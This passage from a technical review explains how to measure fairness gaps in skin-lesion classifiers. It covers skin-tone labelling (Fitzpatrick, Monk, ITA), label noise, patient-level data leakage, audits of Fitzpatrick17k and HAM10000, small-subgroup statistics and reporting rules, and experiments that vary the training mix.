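The Fitzpatrick scale classifies skin by how it burns and tans, not by its colour. Its original purpose was to help doctors choose doses of ultraviolet light for treatment, and a doctor assigns the type by asking how the patient's skin reacts to the sun. Type I skin always burns, and type VI never does. Shah and colleagues point out that a person's type stays the same while their skin colour changes with sun exposure. Most image datasets lack the patients' answers, so annotators have to guess the type from a picture.

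*Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (Weir, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people can judge Fitzpatrick skin type from images. The study included 64 patients, spread almost evenly across the six types. Dermatologists assigned each type from the patient's own description of burning and tanning. Users of an annotation app then judged the type from dermoscopic images, and their majority label matched the dermatologist's for 55.8% of lesions. The match was 80% for type VI and 74% for type I, but only 36% for type IV.

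Doctors can also disagree about a person's Fitzpatrick type. In *The Social Construction of Categorical Data* (Willem, Wollek and colleagues, 2025), one of the creators of PAD-UFES-20 says that one doctor might choose type II and another type III for the same person. His team recorded Fitzpatrick type only as a backup to questions about the parents' ancestry, which it used as a rough guide to skin colour.

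Some findings hold even when skin type labels are uncertain. Fitzpatrick17k has two sets of these labels from different annotation companies, and *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* uses both to study how often dermatologists marked redness in the images. Within the same disease, the odds of a redness label on dark skin were 0.17 times those on light skin with one set and 0.14 times with the other.

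The Monk scale has ten shades, which an annotator compares directly with the skin. In the study by Weir and colleagues, two raters who used it in person reached an agreement of 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. One of them later rated the same patients from photographs. In white light, these ratings were on average 0.7 of a shade lighter than those made in person. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), annotators chose the same shade for 38.8% of images and came within one shade for 88%.

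Taking the median of several annotators' ratings, as in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), reduces the effect of individual differences but does not remove errors that all the annotators share, such as those caused by lighting.

### Computing skin tone from pixels

The individual typology angle (ITA) replaces the annotator with a formula. Software first converts the colour of healthy skin into L*, which runs from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and b*, which is negative for blue and positive for yellow. Then:

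ITA = arctan((L* − 50)/b*) × 180/π

A higher angle means lighter skin. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* gives the usual bands:

| Band | ITA |
|---|---|
| Very light | 55° or more |
| Light | 41° to under 55° |
| Intermediate | 28° to under 41° |
| Tan | 10° to under 28° |
| Brown | −30° to under 10° |
| Dark | Below −30° |

If L* = 65 and b* = 15, the ratio is 15/15 = 1 and the ITA is 45°, which is light. If poor lighting lowers L* to 57, the ratio is 7/15 and the ITA is 25°, so the same skin is classified as tan, two bands darker.

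Bluish lighting can cause a larger error. With L* = 65 and b* = −5, the formula gives −72°, which indicates dark skin. The arctan2 version of the function accounts for the signs of both numbers and gives 108°, which indicates very light skin.

A weakness of the bands, as Weir and colleagues note, is that the original ones came from measurements of people of European ancestry, and researchers added the darker bands later. Some researchers instead derive the groups from the data. The Bologna study did this with a Gaussian mixture, a statistical clustering model.

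A colorimeter, which measures colour at the skin's surface, avoids most lighting problems. In the study by Weir and colleagues, agreement between repeated colorimeter readings was 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Agreement between the colorimeter and ITA values computed from dermoscopic images of the same sites was only 0.00 to 0.19.

But different devices can disagree. Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, measured the foreheads of 52 people with two commercial devices, and one gave ITA values 36° lower on average than the other. The lower-reading device put one person who reported having type I skin at −32°, in the dark band. Dataset creators should therefore name the device they used, and researchers should not pool readings from different devices without checking that they agree.

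### Three fairness results from the same predictions

To compute one ITA per image, software has to separate healthy skin from hair and the lesion, then summarise thousands of pixels. Kalb, Kushibar and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification*, compared published ways of doing this on HAM10000, the training set for the 2018 ISIC competition. They trained a classifier for seven conditions and grouped the same test predictions by each of three skin tone estimates. They measured performance by balanced accuracy, the average sensitivity across the seven conditions.

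| How the software estimates skin tone | Apparent pattern in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| A neural network outlines healthy skin, and the software takes a median colour | Falls as skin gets darker |
| The software measures eight patches near the edge and keeps the lightest | Lowest for the lightest and the darkest skin |
| The same patches, with arctan2 | Lowest for the lightest skin, and mostly higher for darker skin |

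A developer could therefore report that the classifier disadvantages either darker or lighter skin, depending on the skin-tone estimator. Just switching to arctan2 moved about 21.6% of the images from a darker group into the lightest one.

The first and third methods agreed on only eight images with an ITA of 28° or less. These pictures were dark, but a dermatologist who looked at them judged that they probably showed skin of type III or lighter. Kalb and colleagues concluded that the dataset presumably contains no images of types IV to VI, in which case none of the three patterns is evidence about patients with dark skin.

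### Coarser groups, or none

Critics of the Fitzpatrick scale argue that it divides light skin more finely than dark skin. Shah and colleagues tested the effect of coarser groups by merging two lighter ones, types I–II and types III–IV. They trained one classifier on each group and a third on a random mixture of both. Each classifier had 165 training images, and they repeated the experiment 20 times.

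On test images of types I and II, the average AUC was 0.87 for the classifier trained on that group and 0.84 for the one trained on the mixture. On types III and IV, the figures were 0.89 and 0.86, but this difference was not statistically significant. The experiment suggests that broad groups can hide differences that matter in training. Shah and colleagues did not test whether dividing types V and VI more finely would help.

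Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting*, treated skin tone as a continuous quantity. Their training method gives more weight to images with unusual skin tones:

1. Mask the hair and the lesion, compute the ITA of every remaining pixel, and count the pixels in each 1° interval. This gives a histogram for each image.
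2. Combine the training histograms into one reference by taking the median in each interval, then compute the distance d between each image's histogram and the reference.
3. Estimate how common each distance is. A kernel density estimate does this by placing a small bell curve at each training image's distance and adding the curves together. The result is a density f(d), which is high where there are many similar images.
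4. Multiply each image's training error by the weight w(d) = 1 − (f(d) − f_min)/(f_max − f_min), where f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest densities.

Suppose the density ranges from 0.5 to 4.5. An image at a density of 4.1 gets a weight of 1 − 3.6/4 = 0.1, and one at 0.9 gets 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.9. The same error therefore counts nine times as much for the rarer image. An image at the highest density gets a weight of 0 and does not affect training.

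Paxton and colleagues tested three networks on 1,980 images from HAM10000, 1,585 of which were in the lightest skin-tone group. Within this group, they estimated that the accuracy of one network under standard training fell by about 20% as ITA rose from 60° to 120°. A comparison between groups would miss this pattern. But an ITA above 90° requires a negative b*, which makes an image bluish, so the drop may reflect cameras or lighting rather than unusually light skin.

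Reweighting had mixed results. Paxton and colleagues measured the correlation between accuracy and the number of training images with similar skin tones, where 0 means no link. With the distance measure they judged best, reweighting moved the correlation from 0.38 to −0.18 in one network and from −0.36 to 0.08 in another, and hardly changed it in the third. With a different distance measure, the correlation in the third network rose from 0.49 to 0.88. The darkest group had only four test images, and Kalb and colleagues' findings suggest that even these may not show dark skin. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the method helps patients with dark skin.

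### How wrong labels change a measured gap

Random errors in group labels usually make a gap look smaller, because each labelled group contains some members of the other. For example, if a model detects cancer in 90% of 900 cancer patients with light skin and 70% of 100 with dark skin, the true gap in sensitivity is 20 percentage points. If annotators mislabel a random 10% of each group, the group labelled dark will contain 90 patients with dark skin and 90 with light skin, so its measured sensitivity will be about 80%. Measured sensitivity in the group labelled light will stay close to 90%, so the gap will appear to be about 10 points.

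- The "light" group has 810 patients with light skin and 10 with dark skin. Its sensitivity is (810 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.7)/820 = 89.8%.
- The "dark" group has 90 patients with dark skin and 90 with light skin. Its sensitivity is (90 × 0.7 + 90 × 0.9)/180 = 80%.

The measured gap is 9.8 points, about half the true gap. This is because, with 10% of people recorded in the wrong group, half of those recorded in the smaller group belong to the larger one.

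Errors in labelling skin tone can create an apparent gap between groups when their cause also makes the classifier fail. Suppose a test set has 900 photographs of cancers on light skin and 100 on dark skin, and 10% of each group are dim. For both skin tones, the classifier finds 90% of cancers in well-lit photographs and 60% in dim ones, so its sensitivity is 87% in each group. If software mislabels the 90 dim photographs of light skin as dark skin, the "light" group keeps only well-lit photographs and has a sensitivity of 90%. The "dark" group now has 90 well-lit and 100 dim photographs, and its sensitivity is (90 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.6)/190 = 74%. The measured gap is 16 points, but the true gap is zero. A developer who trusted this result might collect more images of dark skin instead of improving the clinic's lighting.

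### What to record, and how to report what is missing

Weir and colleagues recommend labelling skin tone when staff take the image, because nobody can fully recover it from the picture later. Where the law allows a clinic to collect these attributes, a dataset could include the following:

| Attribute | What to record | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Age in years on the day of the image | The health record, checked with the patient |
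| Sex | Sex at birth, with gender in a separate field if needed | The patient |
| Fitzpatrick type | The answers about burning and tanning, and the resulting type | The patient answers and a clinician assigns the type |
| Skin tone | Monk shade of healthy skin, plus a colorimeter reading and the device's name if available | Trained staff, in person |

Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues advise using more than one method for skin tone, since no method is an accepted standard. The results should stay in separate columns. *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (2024), which presents the SCIN dataset, records the donors' self-reported Fitzpatrick types separately from the dermatologists' estimates. By contrast, *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* uses the type from the health record where available and an estimate from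 the images otherwise. A dataset that combines sources in this way needs another column to show where each value came from.

Datasets should also record why a value is missing. PAD-UFES-20 leaves a field blank when a value is missing and enters "UNK" when the patient did not know the answer. A separate code for patients who declined to answer would also be useful. Developers should report how many values are missing for each skin condition, and give the fairness results both with an "unknown" group and without the incomplete records. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) does this for software that handles health insurance requests, and reached the same conclusions about age and sex either way.

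For PAD-UFES-20, neither dropping the records with no recorded sex nor grouping them as "unknown" would be enough. Dropping them removes two thirds of the lesions that are not cancer. The "unknown" group contains no cancers, so sensitivity cannot be calculated for it.

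## Counting patients: what small numbers can and cannot show

A large test set can still have very few patients with a given condition in a given subgroup. With 27 conditions, five age bands and two sexes, there are 270 combinations, or cells, so a test set of 2,000 patients has an average of about seven per cell. Real datasets are more uneven, because a few common conditions account for most visits. A condition that affects 1% of the 2,000 patients accounts for 20, an average of two per cell. Adding six skin types gives 1,620 cells, most of which would have one patient or none.

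Subgroups in hospital records also become small when several attributes are combined. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 patients with diabetes. Of the 2,689 women, 620 were over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of sex, age and race or ethnicity, eight had fewer than ten patients and nearly half had fewer than 25.

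Many fairness measures use only some of the patients in a subgroup. Sensitivity, for example, depends only on patients with the disease, so if 2% of a subgroup of 1,000 patients have cancer, it is calculated from 20 cases. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) therefore treats the number of positive cases in the smaller subgroup as the effective sample size for equalised odds.

### Why the patient is the unit

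Two photographs of the same rash share the patient's skin, the disease and usually the camera. If the classifier misses the disease in one photograph, it will probably miss it in the other, so the second adds little information. The design effect measures how much this matters:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of images per patient, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 (images of the same patient are no more alike than images of different patients) to 1 (they always give the same result). The effective sample size is the number of images divided by the design effect. For 300 images of 100 patients, m is 3. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 2 and the effective sample size is 150. If ρ is 1, the effective sample size is 100.

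Counting records instead of patients can change a study's conclusions. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed 4,282 audio clips, from only 105 speakers, that earlier researchers had used to compare speech recognition systems across race and gender. When they treated every clip as independent, they found that race and gender together had a significant effect beyond the separate effects of each. When they averaged each speaker's results first, the separate effects remained but the evidence for the additional effect disappeared.

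Minimum counts can also mislead if they count records rather than patients. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether fairness audits are reproducible, required at least 30 positive and 30 negative records per group before comparing error rates. One racial group in its diabetes data met the requirement with 31 positive hospital visits from 24 patients.

Some datasets do not record which images belong to the same patient. Researchers can then test how strong the within-patient correlation would have to be to overturn a result, as *Resource allocation under uncertainty and equity constraints in Parkinson's disease care* does for 1,813 hospital episodes without patient identifiers. Suppose a classifier shows a gap of 12 percentage points with a standard error of 5 points, a ratio of 2.4. The gap stops being significant at the 5% level when the design effect reaches (2.4/1.96)²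 = 1.5. With two images per patient, this happens at a correlation of ρ = 0.5, which is quite plausible for photographs of the same lesion.

### Keeping each patient on one side of the split

Developers divide a dataset into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set for the final result. If images of one patient end up in both the training and test sets, the classifier can recognise the patient instead of the disease. This form of data leakage makes performance look better than it would be on new patients.

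To prevent leakage, developers should assign each patient to one of the three sets and put all of that patient's images there. Splitting by image almost guarantees leakage when patients have many images. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examines a public source of 3,064 brain scan images from 233 patients. In one collection, 201 test images could be traced to this source, and 192 of them had another image of the same patient in the training set.

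The skin image dataset HAM10000 has 10,015 images but only 7,470 distinct lesions. In *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh found 641 lesions with images in both the training and test sets of DermaMNIST, a popular version of HAM10000 with smaller images. Their corrected version moves every image of these lesions to the training set, which shrinks the test set from 2,005 images to 1,227. It separates lesions but not patients, so images of two moles from one person could still be split between the training and test sets.

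Leakage can also create a fairness gap. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 80% on new patients of either sex and 100% on patients it saw in training. If 40% of the men's test images and 10% of the women's show patients from the training set, measured sensitivity is 88% for men and 82% for women, a six-point gap caused entirely by the split.

Patient identifiers can be wrong or missing. *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection* (2025) lists 45 instances in PAD-UFES-20 of two patients sharing a lesion number, as well as identical images under different lesion numbers. Fitzpatrick17k and DDI have no patient identifiers, so *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) could split Fitzpatrick17k only by image, after grouping matching images.

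Searching for duplicates helps, but some methods miss many of them. A file hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, finds only exact copies. *LENS-GRF* (2026) uses hashes to find identical acne photographs in the training and test sets of a public dataset, but notes that a different crop of the same photograph has a different hash. *DermoGPT* (2026), a dermatology model, combines a patient-level split with perceptual hashing, which gives similar-looking images similar codes. An audit of Fitzpatrick17k showed that even perceptual hashing can miss most near duplicates.

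### Audits of Fitzpatrick17k

Abhishek and colleagues used software to score the similarity of every pair of images in Fitzpatrick17k. A reviewer then checked the 1,425 pairs with a score above 0.95 and confirmed that 1,402 were duplicates. Some were exact copies, and others differed in crop, lighting or resolution.

These pairs also showed how unreliable the labels are. Of the 1,425 pairs, 93 had different diagnoses. The skin type labels differed in 803 pairs, and in 199 of these by more than one step. A classifier cannot be right about both copies of an image that has two diagnoses, and a fairness analysis may count the same person in two subgroups.

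The audit also found images of plants, animals and microscope slides. The original experiments lacked a separate test set and used the same images to choose the best version of the network and to report its accuracy. The cleaned dataset has fixed training, validation and test sets.

After the data were cleaned, accuracy on a random test set was 24.1%, compared with 20.2% in the original study, but on images that a dermatologist had verified it fell from 26.7% to 4.7%. The training sets, test sets and settings also changed, so these differences do not measure the effect of the duplicates. On the cleaned random test set, accuracy was lowest for skin type II (21.1%) and highest for type V (32.1%). For type VI it was 26.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points over three training runs. That standard deviation reflects only the randomness of training, not the uncertainty from having a limited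 number of test images. Even with 100 independent test images, an accuracy of 26% would have a 95% interval of 18% to 35%.

Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025), in *CleanPatrick*, later collected 496,377 judgments on the original dataset from 933 crowd workers with medical knowledge. They classified 4% of the images as off-topic, 21% as near duplicates and 32% as wrongly labelled. The share of wrong labels is far above the 3.4% from the original expert check of 504 images.

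Three medical experts reviewed a sample for each problem. They agreed with the crowd on 96% of the off-topic images and near duplicates, but on only 67% of the label errors. The samples were chosen to include many doubtful cases, so agreement across the whole dataset may be higher. But the experts often disagreed with one another about label errors, so 32% is a rough estimate.

The best software ranked near duplicates well, with an AUC of 0.92, while perceptual hashing did no better than chance. The best AUC for label errors was 0.58. Developers can therefore automate much of the search for duplicates but still need experts to check diagnoses.

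### How much a given number of cancers can show

Suppose a classifier finds 17 of the 20 cancers in a subgroup, a sensitivity of 85%. A confidence interval gives the range of true sensitivities that are reasonably compatible with this result. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. With an observed share p, n patients and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

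For p = 0.85 and n = 20, the Wilson interval is 64% to 95%, so the classifier might miss one cancer in 20 or more than one in three. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 69% to 101%, and the upper limit is impossible. If the classifier found all 20 cancers, the simple formula would give 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval would be 84% to 100%.

Comparing two subgroups takes many more cases. Suppose the true sensitivities are p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.80. A study with 80% power has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. The number of cancers needed in each subgroup is:

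n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of the two sensitivities, here 0.85. The result is 199 cancers per subgroup. If 2% of patients have cancer, the study needs about 10,000 patients per subgroup. Detecting a gap half as large, between 90% and 85%, takes 686 cancers per subgroup.

Few clinical datasets are this big. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compares how well two kinds of model work in clinical subgroups. It could calculate a required sample size for 156 subgroups and had adequate power in only 57 of them.

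With more than two subgroups, the best and worst results will differ by chance alone. Suppose five subgroups each have 50 cancers and the true sensitivity is 85% in all of them. The standard error of each estimate is √(0.85 × 0.15/50), or about 5 points. The highest and lowest of the five estimates will differ by 2.33 standard errors on average, or about 12 points. A developer who reports this difference as the fairness gap would wrongly suggest a substantial problem.

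| Cancers per subgroup | 95% interval for a sensitivity of 85% | Gap detectable between two subgroups with 80% power | Expected best-to-worst gap among five equal subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64–95% | 32 points | 19 points |
| 40 | 71–93% | 22 points | 13 points |
| 100 | 77–91% | 14 points | 8 points |
| 200 | 79–89% | 10 points | 6 points |
| 400 | 81–88% | 7 points | 4 points |

The detectable gaps in the table are approximate and assume sensitivities near 85%. They explain why the attribute with the largest gap may not have the strongest evidence. Using simulated data on 15 patient attributes, Roy and colleagues found that the number of significant results correlated more strongly with the gap divided by the smallest detectable gap (rank correlation 0.78) than with the gap itself (0.56).

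Testing many subgroups creates further false alarms. With ten independent tests at the 5% level and no true differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 40%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For ten tests, this raises the number of cancers needed in the example from 199 to 338 per subgroup. Developers can limit this increase by choosing a few important comparisons in advance.

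### Estimating the gap itself

A report should give an interval for the gap between subgroups as well as for each subgroup. Suppose a classifier finds 180 of 200 cancers in men and 164 of 200 in women. The 95% intervals for the two detection rates, 85% to 93% and 76% to 87%, overlap, but the interval for the eight-point gap is 1 to 15 points, which excludes zero. If the classifier instead finds 45 of 50 cancers in men and 40 of 50 in women, the gap is ten points, but its interval runs from −4 to 24 points, so the data do not show which sex the classifier serves better.

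A permutation test can show whether the gap between the best and worst of several subgroups is larger than expected by chance. The analyst shuffles the subgroup labels among patients with the same true diagnosis, recalculates the gap, and repeats this many times. With five subgroups of 50 cancers each and a sensitivity of 85%, only about one shuffle in 20 would produce a gap above 19 points. All images of a patient must stay together in the shuffle, or the test will produce too many false positives.

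Another approach is to correct the estimate. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that common summaries of differences between groups, including the best-to-worst gap, are too high on average. In their simulations, the error grew as they divided the same 5,000 people into more groups. A classifier can therefore appear less fair across six skin types than across two sexes even if the true differences are equally large.

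Lum and colleagues focused on the variance between groups because its bias has an exact formula. The observed variance is, on average, the true variance plus the average sampling variance of the groups' estimates. Subtracting the second part gives:

corrected variance = observed variance − (1/K) Σ Yₖ(1 − Yₖ)/nₖ

where K is the number of groups, and Yₖ and nₖ are the observed sensitivity and number of cancers in group k. Suppose five groups of 50 have sensitivities of 78%, 82%, 86%, 88% and 90%. The observed variance is 0.0023 and the average sampling variance is 0.0025. The corrected value is below zero, so the analyst reports zero. The 12-point gap is no larger than chance would explain, although a real gap could still exist.

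A bootstrap interval for this variance needs a second correction. The usual bootstrap resamples the test patients with replacement and recalculates the variance each time. The observed sensitivities already include chance differences, and resampling adds more of about the same size, so Lum and colleagues subtract roughly twice the sampling variance from each bootstrap result. In simulations with 100 groups and no true differences, intervals from the doubly corrected estimate contained the true value of zero more than 99% of the time, while those from the uncorrected and singly corrected estimates never did. When there were true differences, the doubly corrected intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time.

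The correction depends on accurate sampling variances. If an analyst treats three images of the same patient as independent, the formula subtracts too little and still overstates the differences between groups. It also subtracts too little when groups are very small. For example, if the classifier finds all five cancers in a group, the estimated sampling variance is zero. Dividing by nₖ − 1 instead of nₖ corrects this small-group error on average.

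### Borrowing strength from similar patients

Statistical models can improve an estimate for a small subgroup by using data from other subgroups. The simplest version pulls every estimate towards the overall average, and pulls hardest where there are few patients. The empirical Bayes formula that Herlihy and colleagues tested is:

estimate = M + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (observed value − M)

M is the average across subgroups, τ² is the estimated variance of the true values between subgroups, and σ² is the sampling variance of the subgroup's result. Suppose M is 85% and τ is 5 percentage points. If the classifier finds six of ten cancers in a subgroup, the formula moves the estimate from 60% to 81%. If it finds 120 of 200, the estimate moves only to 65%.

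This method assumes that the small subgroup resembles the others. When it does, the adjusted estimate is usually closer to the truth. But if the true sensitivity in the subgroup those ten patients represent is 60%, the adjustment hides most of a serious problem. The method does the most harm when a subgroup differs most from the rest, and there may be too few patients to detect the difference.

Herlihy and colleagues' structured regression makes more specific use of similarity. It predicts the performance in each subgroup from separate effects of, for example, age, sex and race, plus an extra effect for each combination. The analyst chooses the effects θ that minimise:

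Σ (predicted value − observed value)²/σ² + λ Σ |θ|

The first sum rewards a close fit, especially in large subgroups. The second penalises large effects, so the model includes an extra effect only if the data support it well. Setting λ to 0 returns the observed values, and a very large λ gives every subgroup the same value. The analyst chooses λ by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to part of the data and tests it on the rest.

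On repeated samples of 5,000 diabetes records, estimates from structured regression were much more accurate than the observed values, especially in subgroups of 25 patients or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Narrowing an interval by 20% is equivalent to having about 56% more patients, which would still be too few in a subgroup of six.

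A classifier may do worse in older women than the separate effects of age and sex predict. If the test set includes few older women, the penalty used in the estimation can remove this extra effect, and the estimate will then overstate performance in this group. With enough patients in every subgroup, the estimates approach the true values.

In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) model the classifier's scores instead of its error rates. Their evaluation model describes how scores vary with the true diagnosis, the subgroup and other patient data. The analyst simulates many scores from this model and uses them to calculate sensitivity or AUC. In the paper's example, an estimate for patients aged 65 to 80 with type II skin also uses data from other patients in that age band and others with that skin type.

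The result depends on whether the evaluation model fits. In simulations where the effects of patient characteristics depended on each other, a model that only added these effects gave worse AUC estimates than each subgroup's own data. Miller and colleagues recommend checking how well the model predicts held-out scores, and using the estimate from the subgroup's own data if a simple description of the subgroup's scores predicts better. In a cell with five patients, though, there is little data for this check. When Herlihy and colleagues tested model-based metrics on the diabetes records, the confidence intervals were too narrow and missed the true value more often than they should.

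### Merging conditions and pooling clinics

Merging conditions also puts more patients in each cell. Grouping 27 conditions into three categories would reduce the 270 cells to 30, with an average of 67 patients each. Subgroups can still be compared fairly if the classifier performs similarly on the conditions in each category, or if the subgroups have the same mix of them. Otherwise, differences in the mix can create or hide a gap, as in the earlier example of basal cell carcinoma and melanoma. Categories should at least group conditions that are treated similarly. Combining melanoma with harmless moles as "pigmented lesions" would hide the most dangerous error, which is mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole.

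Pooling patients from several clinics assumes that the classifier works about equally well at each one. Suppose its sensitivity is 90% at clinic A and 70% at clinic B, regardless of skin tone. If 160 of 200 cancer patients with light skin attend A and 160 of 200 with dark skin attend B, pooled sensitivity is 86% for light skin and 74% for dark skin. The analyst can avoid mistaking this difference between clinics for an effect of skin tone by comparing subgroups within each clinic and then combining the differences. The 12-point gap would still affect patients, but closing it would require finding out what is wrong at clinic B.

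Patients from the same clinic are more alike than patients chosen at random, so the design effect applies to clinics too. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes a survey with an average of 121 patients per practice. With groups of that size, an intraclass correlation of only 0.01 gives a design effect of 2.2 and cuts the effective sample size by more than half.

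Clinics that use the same classifier can share results without fully merging their data. *SureMap* (Khodak, 2024) presents a method that uses data from the developer or other users to improve one user's subgroup estimates. Its estimates were more accurate than those of several competing methods. However, the shared results could be a poor guide for a clinic whose camera or patients differ from everyone else's.

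### Balanced and representative test sets

A representative test set has the same mix of patients as the clinic, while a balanced one has equal numbers from each subgroup, which makes it better at detecting performance gaps between them. Suppose a developer can collect 400 cancer cases, and 5% of the clinic's cancer patients have dark skin. A representative set would have 380 patients with lighter skin and 20 with dark skin, and could reliably detect only gaps of about 23 percentage points or more. With 200 patients in each group, the smallest detectable gap would be about ten points.

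Balancing the test set makes its overall average less useful. If sensitivity is 90% on lighter skin and 70% on dark skin, the average is 80% on the balanced set but 89% for the clinic's patients. The developer can recover the clinic's figure by weighting each subgroup's sensitivity by its share of the clinic's cancer patients. Predictive values need a further correction if cancer is more common in the test set than in the clinic.

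How the developer recruits the additional patients also affects the comparison between subgroups. If patients with dark skin come from a specialist hospital and the others from general practice, the comparison mixes the effect of skin tone with that of disease severity. A good plan is to measure overall performance and predictive values on a representative sample, and to add patients from the smaller subgroups at the same clinics for the comparison.

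### When to report "not enough data"

To avoid publishing unreliable percentages, the US National Center for Health Statistics suppresses any percentage based on a sample size or effective sample size below 30, according to a presentation published by the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology (FCSM). The centre also considers the width of the confidence interval. CDC tables replace unreliable percentages with an asterisk.

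Thirty is a minimum and does not guarantee a useful result. If a classifier finds 26 of 30 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is still 70% to 95%. Some comparisons need more than 30 patients to show any difference. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate this limit for flag rates in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If a classifier flags 10% of all patients, flagging nobody in a subgroup is significant evidence of a difference only if the subgroup has at least 35 members.

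Omitting results for subgroups below a fixed minimum size can also hide dangerous failures. If a classifier misses all six melanomas in a subgroup, the 95% interval for sensitivity is 0% to 39%. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but even 39% would be unacceptable. Reports should therefore give raw counts for small subgroups, such as "0 of 6", instead of an asterisk.

A developer can combine these ideas into one rule:

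1. Before seeing the results, choose a minimum performance for every subgroup and the largest acceptable gap, for example a sensitivity of 80% and a gap of ten points.
2. For each measure, count the patients who contribute to it. For sensitivity, these are the patients with the disease.
3. If there are fewer than 30, or the effective sample size is below 30, report the raw count and its interval, and write "not enough data" in place of the percentage. If the whole interval is below the minimum performance, also report a failure.
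4. If there are at least 30 in each subgroup, calculate the interval for the gap. Report an acceptable gap if the whole interval is within the limit in both directions, and an excessive one if the whole interval is beyond it. In any other case, report "not enough data to decide".
5. Give the smallest gap the test could reliably have detected.

Under this rule, the gap between 45 of 50 and 40 of 50 cancers is undecided, because its interval runs from −4 to 24 points. The gap between 180 of 200 and 164 of 200 is also undecided. Its interval runs from 1 to 15 points, so there is a gap, but it could be smaller or larger than ten points. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* uses a similar limit of five points in either direction and does not treat the lack of a significant difference as proof of equality.

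*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating a subgroup as unresolved when it is too small to test. If there is reason to suspect harm, it suggests looking at other evidence, such as the features the model uses and how people make decisions with it. For a skin classifier, a dermatologist could review every missed cancer in the subgroup while the clinic collects more cases. Until there are enough to test, the clinic could avoid using the classifier to reassure patients in that subgroup without a doctor's review.

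## Finding out why a gap exists

A fairness gap can come from the training data, the labels, the images or the diseases themselves, and each cause needs a different remedy. More photographs of women, for example, will not help if many of the women's diagnoses are wrong. Researchers can test a suspected cause by changing it, retraining the classifier and measuring the gap again.

### Changing the mix of patients

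Raumanns and colleagues used this approach to find out how much the mix of sexes and ages in the training data explains gaps in skin cancer detection. They started with 35,884 dermoscopic images from the ISIC archive, one per patient, and 7,074 of the images showed malignant lesions.

Adding or removing women would also have changed the patients' ages and the share of cancers. The researchers therefore used linear programming, a method for maximizing a quantity under constraints, to include as many malignant lesions as possible. The constraints fixed the share of women, required as many benign lesions as malignant ones, and required equal numbers of patients above and below 60 within each sex. For example, if an archive has malignant lesions from 1,100 men under 60 and 2,500 older men, a men-only dataset can include at most 2,200 of these lesions, because only 1,100 of the older men can be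 matched with younger ones.

The seven datasets had 0%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% and 100% women. Each had 4,412 lesions, so differences in size could not explain the results. About 80% of the lesions were for training and the rest for validation. A separate test set had 1,264 lesions, half of them from women. The researchers repeated the procedure with five random seeds, each of which split the data differently.

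For age, they built a younger, a balanced and an older dataset, each with equal numbers of men and women and of benign and malignant lesions. These datasets differed in size. Multiplying each band's share by the total gives the approximate number of training images:

| Age band | Younger | Balanced | Older |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and under | 1,659 | 824 | 117 |
| 51–60 | 1,422 | 824 | 235 |
| 61–70 | 948 | 824 | 470 |
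| 71–80 | 474 | 824 | 704 |
| 81 and over | 237 | 824 | 822 |
| Total | 4,740 | 4,120 | 2,348 |

### Three training methods

Raumanns and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network, in three ways. Each used a different loss, the number that training is meant to reduce.

Standard training uses only the diagnosis. If y is 1 for a malignant lesion and 0 for a benign one, and ŷ is the predicted probability of malignancy, the loss for one lesion is:

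L(diagnosis) = −[y ln ŷ + (1 − y) ln(1 − ŷ)]

The "reinforcing" method adds a second output that predicts the patient's sex or age from the same features used for diagnosis. The total loss is L(diagnosis) + L(attribute), with equal weights. For sex, L(attribute) has the same form as the diagnosis loss. For age, it is the squared error after rescaling age to between 0 and 1. Training the features for two tasks is meant to make them depend less on quirks of the training data.

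Adversarial training also uses a second head, but trains the encoder to make that head fail. In effect, the encoder minimises L(diagnosis) − λ × L(attribute), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For age, L(attribute) is −r², where r is the correlation between predicted and true age, so training pushes the encoder towards features that give no correlation.
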